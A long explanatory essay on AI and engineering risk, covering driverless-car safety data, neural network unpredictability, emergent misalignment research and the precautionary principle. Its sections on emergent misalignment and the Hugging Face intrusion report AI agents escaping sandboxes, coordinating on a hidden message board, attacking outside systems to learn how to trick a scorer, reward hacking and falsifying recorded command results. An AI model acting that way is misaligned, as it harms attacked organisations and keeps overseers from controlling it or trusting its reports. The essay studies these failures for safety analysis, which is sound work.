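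Injuries are common enough to measure. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the first 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo did the research itself, and the exact percentages depend on corrections for the many minor crashes that human drivers don't report. But an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, based on liability claims over 25 million miles, also found large reductions. Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same roads. This conclusion does not extend to other companies' cars, or to snowy roads, where Waymo has little experience.

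Averages can also hide a fault that every car shares. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. No child had been hurt, so the injury figures did not show the fault. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that cars blocked junctions while waiting for replies. Even a million uneventful trips on ordinary days would have been little help in predicting this. Waymo also changes its software often, so versions no longer in use drove part of the 127 million miles. Littlewood and Strigini's point about repairs applies here, although a fleet this large can quickly test each new version for the more common kinds of crash.

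### Deciding what risk is acceptable

No amount of driving will bring the risk to zero, so engineers need a different standard. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, explain why some risk will always remain. Automated cars work in an open context, which is an environment that developers cannot fully describe in advance. Developers can learn more by studying roads and improving sensors, but people will keep doing things on roads that nobody has thought of. This problem would remain even if people had written every rule the software followed.

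ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable according to society's valid moral concepts. This makes the acceptable level of risk a question for politics and law rather than engineering. In 2017 a German government ethics commission proposed that automated driving is justifiable only if it is expected to cause less harm overall than human driving. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, the aim is for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

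Both tests compare the cars with something people already accept, so engineers can check the cars against ordinary crash statistics without having to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The tests are less useful for a technology that replaces nothing. They also give little information about who bears the risk. A car that halved total deaths but killed more cyclists would pass a comparison of totals, and many people would think that unfair. ISO 26262 covers physical harm, and Nolte and colleagues note that broader definitions include problems such as obstructing emergency crews.

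Whatever the threshold, developers may find after release that they underestimated the risk. Nolte and colleagues therefore want them to keep monitoring cars in use, correct faults and, in severe cases, take the whole fleet off the road. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Because of a software error in assessing the collision, it then pulled over, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise took all its driverless cars off American roads within days.

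## Systems that are trained rather than designed

Driverless cars recognise pedestrians with neural networks, and nobody wrote the rules those networks follow. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Developers choose the data, the measure of error and the general layout of the network, and training keeps whatever behaviour scores well.

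Most methods of assurance begin with a specification, but developers of learned systems rarely have a complete one. They use training because nobody can state precisely what a pedestrian looks like or what makes an answer helpful. Training uses a score in place of the missing specification, and a system can score well without doing what its developers wanted. Wiener's imaginary bottle factory had this fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of a program trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to collect the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race.

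A trained network is also hard to inspect. In most machines, engineers can examine one component and work out what it does. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that neural networks have almost no parts that can be understood separately in this way, and concludes that they are inherently uncontrollable and unreliable apart from their statistical guarantees. That exception is large, since the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is also statistical. People can also control some things without understanding them well, as a thermostat shows. But statistical evidence covers only conditions like those tested, and it is weak for rare disasters.

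A network that learns one task and then trains on a second often loses its ability to do the first, because the new training changes the same parameters without regard to the old task. Developers can prevent this by mixing old examples into the new training, but this takes more computation as tasks accumulate. Companies routinely train large models further without erasing most of their abilities, so Erden's claim that present methods cannot add new knowledge to old at all is too strong. Still, a developer who retrains a network has to test all of it again, whereas an engineer who replaces one valve can usually assume that the other valves work as before.

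Learned systems can surprise people in at least four ways. They may answer the same question differently on different occasions, have abilities nobody forecast, change in ways their training data did not suggest, or make different mistakes each time they attempt a task. Researchers have studied each separately, with much more success on some than on others.

### Different answers to the same question

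A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Users can turn the randomness off, so that the program always picks the most likely token. Even then, the same question often gets different answers, although in principle the answer should always be the same.

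*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, measured the effect. The researchers turned off the randomness in a large Qwen model from Alibaba and asked it 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

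Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the calculations gave identical results whenever the server received identical requests, so the reason was not that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought.

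But a server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions, so each answer depended slightly on how many other people were using the server. When two tokens were almost equally likely, that tiny difference could determine which came next, and the rest of the text then diverged, as Lorenz's simulated weather did when he left off three digits.

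The researchers rewrote the calculations to run in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Engineers can therefore remove this kind of unpredictability completely if they accept slower answers, and investigators can then replay a failure exactly. The fix does not let anyone predict an answer before the model gives it. A model can give the same wrong answer 1,000 times, and a user who rewords the question may get a different answer.

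### Forecasting abilities before training

Training a large model is expensive, so developers would like to know beforehand what it will be able to do. They can forecast one quantity fairly well, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, provided that data and computing power don't run short:

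loss ∝ N^(−α)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimates that a language model's loss falls as a power of its number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.076, so a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16% lower. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

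The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show which tasks a model can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, almost always failed at three-digit addition, while the largest usually succeeded. A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

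P(whole answer right) = p¹⁰

If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, and an answer counts only when all ten tokens are right, its expected score rises from 0.1% to 11% and then 60% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95. A score that gave credit for each correct token would rise steadily.

This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. Someone worried about a dangerous ability may care only about complete success. To forecast that from small models, researchers have to know which task to measure and which partial score to use.

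Forecasts of how well models will perform particular tasks have had mixed results. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues trained a set of small models with 1% of the computing power used to train two larger ones. They used the small models to predict the larger models' accuracy, and came within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests but were off by about seven points on average on four other tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published data and found that performance improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases.

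Such forecasts concern skill, and a skilled model may still behave badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast behaviour. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads a question, and used them to predict, with some success, how well-behaved its answers to that question would be after further training. The effect they were studying, emergent misalignment, had surprised researchers the year before.

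### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. They called the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

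In control experiments, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not change in this way. The size of the effect depended on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

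In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it well beyond programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each field's advice made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the cause was probably not just the loss of that training.

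To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They selected the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training and tested each one by strengthening it in the original model. Ten had a strong effect. The strongest was a feature they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

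One explanation for why narrow training can have broad effects is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from the text they first train on, and later training on bad advice brings out the villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four other models. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched those features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence that the features matter, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of the broad effects as contested.

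Other experiments suggest that the effect is less general than the first reports implied. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models became misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early would have produced a model that had learned at least 90% of the task and was no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart.

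Insecure code may be a weak trigger for misalignment, because *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers 27% of the time after medical or sports fine-tuning and 35% after financial fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to details as minor as the length of the training answers. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of answer length. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of insecure code with only 200 harmless examples. Their result is encouraging but calls for caution, since the same artefact could have contributed to it, although this has not been shown.

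Developers who know about emergent misalignment can test for it and stop training early, but those who fine-tuned models before 2025 had no particular reason to ask a programming assistant what it would do as ruler of the world. Most of the experiments also used deliberately bad data, which a careful company would avoid. Wang and colleagues studied a case closer to ordinary practice, in which a model had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. The model deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage attempts to oversee it, though it did not become broadly malicious.

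### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Suppose one kitchen scale always reads 3 grams too high, while another reads 3 grams too high half the time and 3 grams too low the other half. Statisticians divide the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average reading is from the truth, and variance measures how much the readings scatter around their average. Both scales have an error of 9, all from bias in the first and all from variance in the second.

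Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this division to ask how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. A system that consistently does the wrong thing may be pursuing a goal that its developers never intended. One that does a different wrong thing each time is more like an accident-prone worker. The researchers gave models the same task at least 30 times, usually with different random choices, and calculated

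incoherence = variance / error

which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. (For multiple-choice questions, they used an equivalent formula for probabilities.) The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

In every setting, incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much less consistent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer does not fully explain the pattern. Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest they were no better or slightly worse, and that last trend was noisy.

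Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If, for example, bias² fell from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the total error would fall from 10 to 3 but incoherence would rise from 40% to 67%. Something similar happened when Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so in effect they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

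Averaging 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question cut the variance to roughly a thirty-second of its original size. But an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions by itself, can't use this method when it deletes a file, because a deletion can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence is strongest for tasks that have a known right answer and a score that measures it properly. They acknowledge that bias could dominate instead where training rewards the wrong thing.

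### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, away from each other. They escaped, broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test and had never released the model mainly responsible.

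The behaviour had begun two months earlier. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file. The store gradually became a message board. By the end of May, agents had also reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused the store to fail. The security staff who dealt with the failure did not know about the message board or its significance. They blocked the routes they knew of, rebuilt the store and let the tests resume. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

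*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened next. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, two American organisations that study risks from AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test, but they had wrongly inferred from a paper about the test that the automatic scorer would reject answers they had obviously cheated to get. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

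OpenAI says its own scorer made no such check, so days of intrusion did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. On 20 July OpenAI connected the alarm to the attack, and it announced its involvement the next day.

AI researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, and the boat-racing program had done it a decade earlier. OpenAI found that one of the model's training runs had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. The test made the problem worse, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents seldom gave up. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

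The cooperation was much less expected. Agents shared out the work, took on each other's goals and sometimes stopped working on their own tasks. OpenAI thinks this behavior spread from other training in which agents were allowed to work together, so it may be another case of training having wider effects than anyone intended. Even one of the investigators was surprised, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows.

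The intrusion only partly fits the prediction in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The agents often got in each other's way, but hundreds of them pursued roughly the same unintended aim for days, which is bias as the paper defines it. *The Hot Mess of AI* also suggests that bias would matter most when rewards are faulty.

Much of this was visible early enough to act on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. As with the Iberian blackout, the exact course of events was hard to predict, but people had already seen the mechanism at work. Outsiders know less about why OpenAI did not heed the warnings. The investigators' agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour but not its safeguards or its plans to improve them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent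 root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to trace such behaviour to the training that caused it and to check whether the proposed remedies would work.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed another case, in which its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

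OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack and delayed some of its largest training runs. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It paused training more broadly in September, after an agent in training again got around its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

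### Ways to restore predictability

Some researchers think better engineering can make learned systems predictable enough to trust. Erden wants developers to give up uniform networks and build systems from parts that people can understand, replace and combine with ordinary algorithms. He takes the idea from evolutionary biology, which came to pay more attention to how organisms develop as well as how selection acts on them. If this approach worked, engineers could once again check one component at a time. For now it is a research programme, and the most capable systems are still large neural networks.

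Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has had more success. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned models from normal ones by the activity of the toxic persona feature, which in some cases rose before their ordinary tests detected anything wrong. Vetter and colleagues induced misalignment in up to 62% of a normal model's answers by strengthening a single feature, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal by steering features the other way. Few early-warning signs in engineering have such direct evidence linking them to a cause. But both teams began with models they knew to be misaligned and looked for what had changed. A developer who does not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect cannot make this comparison, and the features that indicate a toxic persona may not reveal a model that cheats on its tests.

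Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the July incident as unsafe. The claim is plausible, because some agents wrote openly that their actions were probably unauthorised, but the outside investigators did not check it. Greenblatt also reports that agents had falsified the recorded result of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts. The examples found were easy to spot and seem to have been trials, but a monitor that relies on such records needs protection from the system it watches.

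A safety case uses such evidence to support each step of a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for hazardous industries, and Google DeepMind has published one about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say safety cases are useful but warn that a good one may no longer show that its writers understood the system. Companies now work under great time pressure, and AI can write a coherent case without anyone understanding it.

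Their remedy is to make the decision-maker demonstrate that understanding by explaining the safety argument, reasoning with it, predicting what would happen if conditions changed, challenging it and revising it. The decision-maker must also list what he or she does not understand. The argument itself must identify its simplifications and justify each as true enough for the decision. This requirement resembles the test that Ord and colleagues apply to models, and it would have been useful in assessing the 737's flapping skin.

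Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. The exercise changed the design as well as the paperwork, which is a good sign. It also raised questions about timing, because the model might become more capable while the safety case was still in force, and robots with faulty code might already be in use by the time anyone noticed a problem. The team devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but has not yet tried them on anyone. A real company would face another obstacle, because AI developers do not give customers safety cases for the models they sell.

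Many safety arguments for AI agents depend on people noticing misbehaviour and stopping it in time. During tests in July, agents were sharing stolen access to Hugging Face by the 10th, but OpenAI's alarm did not come until the 19th. A safety case for those tests would have had to show either that staff would respond much faster or that 1,200 agents could do no serious harm in nine days.

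## Whether caution should grow with a technology's power

How strong a safety case needs to be depends partly on how much harm the system could do. If people will tolerate only a fixed expected loss (the accident rate times the damage per accident), a machine that can do more damage must have fewer accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that they will tolerate one expected death per century. If each accident kills ten people, the machine can have one every 1,000 years, but if each kills 10,000, it can have only one every million years.

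The more damaging machine also needs a longer record to show that it is safe enough. If L is the tolerable loss per year and D is the damage, the accident rate has to be below L/D. By the three-over-T rule, that takes an accident-free run of

T ≈ 3D/L

Demonstrating a low enough accident rate takes 3,000 years of running for a machine whose accident would kill ten people, and three million years for one whose accident would kill 10,000. If an accident would do a thousand times as much damage, the accident rate must be a thousand times lower, which takes about a thousand times as much experience to demonstrate.

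### What the benefits do to the argument

The calculation sets the tolerable loss at one death per century no matter how useful the machine is, but people usually accept more risk from things that do more good. A 400-seat airliner can kill twice as many people in one crash as a 200-seat airliner, but it needs half as many flights to carry the same passengers. If both crash equally often per flight, a passenger runs the same risk in either.

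Suppose a technology brings a benefit B each year and has a yearly probability p of an accident that does damage D. Its net value is B − pD. If a more powerful technology multiplies both the benefit and the damage by k, its net value is

kB − p(kD) = k(B − pD)

which is positive whenever B − pD is positive. For example, a technology might save 20 lives a year and have a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, for a net gain of ten lives a year. With k at 1,000, it would save 20,000 lives a year and risk ten million, for a net gain of 10,000. Anyone who accepts the weaker technology on these grounds must accept the stronger one too, and a year's delay costs a thousand times as much.

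The argument that more power calls for more caution therefore needs a further premise, such as that damage grows faster than benefit. If benefit grows in proportion to k but damage grows with the square of k, the net value is k(B − pkD), which in this example turns negative once k passes 2. But damage does not always grow that fast. The area destroyed by a nuclear bomb's blast grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful destroys about a hundred times the area.

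Risk aversion is another possible reason for caution to grow with a technology's power. Suppose someone with £100 can bet on a coin toss that adds 6% to her money or takes away 5%. After one win and one loss she has 100 × 1.06 × 0.95 = £100.70. If the stakes are ten times larger, so that she gains 60% or loses 50%, the average gain per toss is also ten times larger, but one win and one loss leave her with 100 × 1.6 × 0.5 = £80. She can reasonably take the small bet repeatedly and refuse the large one, because a big loss leaves her with much less money from which to recover. Societies are in a similar position when a loss is too large for anyone outside to insure.

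People might also learn something by waiting. Suppose a technology will bring benefits worth 100 over 20 years but has a 4% chance of a hidden flaw that would do 1,000 in harm. Adopting it now has an expected value of 100 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 60. A two-year study would reduce the benefits by 10. If the study were certain to reveal any flaw, waiting would be worth 0.96 × 90 ≈ 86, but if it could not reveal one, waiting would be worth only 50. Waiting is better than adopting now if the study has more than about a 27% chance of finding a flaw that exists.

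That threshold stays at 27% if every figure is a thousand times larger, so greater power alone doesn't justify waiting longer. It does justify spending more on research, since the study costs about the same whatever the stakes. A study that costs 30 would not be worth doing for the small technology, where even a perfect one gains only about 26, but it would easily be worth doing for the large one.

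### Jonas and the bad forecast

None of these premises gives special weight to losing everything. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that when the existence of humanity is at stake, the bad forecast should take priority over the good one, overriding the ordinary balance of gains and losses. Bertrand Guillaume explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) that Jonas thought modern technology affects the distant future more than people can predict, and that many of its effects are irreversible, so people must act in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Jonas called the deliberate effort to imagine what could go wrong a heuristics of fear.

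Jonas's rule blocks the step in the calculation with k where benefits offset damage. He would let a statesman risk a nation's future to save it from destruction, but not to improve a life that was already tolerable. Under his rule, nobody may risk the whole of humanity for an improvement, however large.

This supplies the missing premise, at least for technologies that could end human life, but whether to accept it is harder to settle. Jonas derived the duty to preserve humanity from a theory of nature in which life is good in itself, and Guillaume thinks Jonas never established the rational metaphysics this needs. Someone can accept the duty without the metaphysics, but then it is a moral starting point that others may reject. The line between rescue and improvement is also unclear. Healthy people would see a medical technology that prevents millions of deaths as an improvement, while the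 patients would see it as a rescue.

The rule also works only when someone has forecast harm. If it were extended to lesser harms, it could have kept lead out of petrol, but it would not have stopped Freon, because nobody had forecast the harm Freon would do.

Jonas knew that successful warnings can look foolish afterwards. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith* (Claremont Review of Books), that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it would be unjust to mock alarmists later because things had turned out well. That is fair, but things also turn out well after a false alarm. With ozone, scientists could tell the difference by measuring chlorine in the stratosphere. If a catastrophe has no measurable early stages, we may never learn whether the warning was right.

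Fear can also justify dangerous remedies. Jonas wondered whether a benign tyranny, or even a "noble lie" told to the public, might be necessary to prevent ecological disaster, and critics have called him an eco-authoritarian. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, replies that these suggestions were themselves warnings, meant to make people change willingly before someone forced them to. Even on this charitable reading, the objection holds, because anyone who takes forecasts of harm seriously should also take seriously the forecast that a tyranny would not stay benign.

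### The precautionary principle

According to Dinneen, scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although he never mentioned it explicitly. Guillaume is more careful and treats Jonas's idea and the principle as different kinds of precaution. The principle entered international environmental policy in several versions, which differ greatly in what they require.

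In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This principle is hard to object to, and governments had already acted this way in 1987, when they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. But because the measures must be cost-effective, governments still have to weigh costs and benefits, so the principle does not by itself require more caution for more powerful technologies.

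The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 is much stricter, stating that activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. No engineer could meet that standard, since no finite description covers everything an artefact might do. The 35 scientists, lawyers and policymakers who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in January 1998 instead put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, though how much that demands depends on what counts as proof.

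The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky action forbids every option. For example, when Germany closed nuclear reactors after Fukushima, coal plants replaced part of their output. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Similarly, a rule against Freon in 1930 would have left toxic ammonia and sulphur dioxide in kitchen refrigerators. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, usually new or vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

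Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, and four colleagues tried to avoid this objection in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) by limiting the principle to ruin, meaning harm that is irreversible and spreads through the whole system. Their main argument, like Yampolskiy's point about yearly risks, is that small risks add up. If a society takes n independent gambles, each with a probability p of ruin, then

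P(survival) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Fifty gambles, each with a 1% chance of ruin, leave only about a 61% chance of surviving them all. Each gamble may have looked worthwhile by itself, but losing one forfeits the benefits of all the later ones.

The formula is correct, but ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the risk per gamble does not fall quickly enough. If the first gamble has a 1% chance of ruin and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total risk never reaches 2%. Refusing a technology can also leave a society exposed to ruin from something else, such as a pandemic the technology could have stopped.

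Deciding which technologies belong in the category is also difficult. Taleb and his colleagues included genetically modified crops, because genes and seeds can spread worldwide, but left out nuclear power, whose accidents they considered local. Farmers have grown modified crops commercially since 1996, and in 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that food from them was less safe than other food. Thirty years without ruin show only that the yearly rate of ruin is below about 10%, so the record cannot settle the matter. The dispute depends on whether anyone can describe a plausible way for a modified crop to ruin the world's ecosystems, and critics think Taleb's group did not.

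Even Sunstein accepted a narrower principle against catastrophe. When people cannot assign probabilities to potentially catastrophic risks, he thought they may give special attention to the worst case, provided they also count the costs of the precaution and any catastrophe it might cause. Despite their reputations, he and Taleb would both single out technologies by whether their harm is catastrophic, which is related to power but not the same. A burst dam can kill thousands, but the flood stays in one valley, while the CFCs from a can of hairspray, a much less powerful technology, spread around the world.

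### Waiting to learn and learning by use

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a problem with trying to learn about a technology before adopting it. He argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, the economy depends on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Freon, for example, would have been easy to ban in 1930, but nobody had a reason to. By 1974 there was a reason, but a ban had become hard.

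Collingridge's dilemma supports another premise of the argument for caution, which is that power and irreversibility tend to grow together. A technology that transforms an economy is likely to be among the hardest to withdraw. But the dilemma is also a reason to doubt the value of delay, because much of the harm becomes visible only through use. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply, for example by building in small units with short construction times and keeping alternatives available.

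LawAI, a research group that works on law and AI, similarly argues that governments should preserve their options, because there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do and how to manage them.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to what he called trial without error, in which nobody may try anything until someone has shown that it will do no harm. He argued that people discover most dangers by trying things on a small scale, and that a society that forbids this also gives up the safety that new technologies bring. He favoured prevention for dangers that people can predict and know how to counter, and resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, for other dangers.

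The first polio vaccine is a good example for his side. In April 1955, soon after mass vaccination began in the United States, some batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Officials suspended the programme in May, tightened the tests and resumed within weeks. American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. A rule that required proof of safety from every manufacturer might have prevented the Cutter deaths, but a delay of even a year would probably have caused more deaths than it prevented.

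Nearly all the harm from the vaccine stopped once doctors stopped using those batches. Wildavsky's method depends on being able to stop harm in this way. Both his method and learning from air crashes are much less useful when the damage is enormous or, as with CFCs, continues after people notice it.

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He was replying to Nick Bostrom, who had urged delay until people know how to control a superintelligence. Agar compares the control problem to extending the range of electric cars, which can't be done overnight but can reasonably be expected to follow from current work. He contrasts this with bringing back a live Tyrannosaurus by time travel, which no existing work leads towards. He thinks that progress in AI will supply the solution to the control problem, so delaying progress would delay the solution.

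Agar accepts that this leaves a small risk of extinction and compares it to the risk of jogging. A run briefly raises a person's chance of a heart attack, but the benefits usually make it worthwhile. Doctors have measured that risk, however, while nobody has measured the risk from AI. Joggers also choose to risk their own lives, whereas AI endangers many people who never agreed to the risk.

His better argument is that the first machines able to act on their own will be clumsy, so people will see unfriendly behaviour early and have many chances to correct it. The Hugging Face intrusion only partly supports this. Those chances help only if people take them, and testing continued even though some staff had noticed misbehaviour weeks before the attack.

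### Resilience or restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the case for resilience into a policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and that will spread over decades, as factories, laws and habits adapt. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power, largely because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it.

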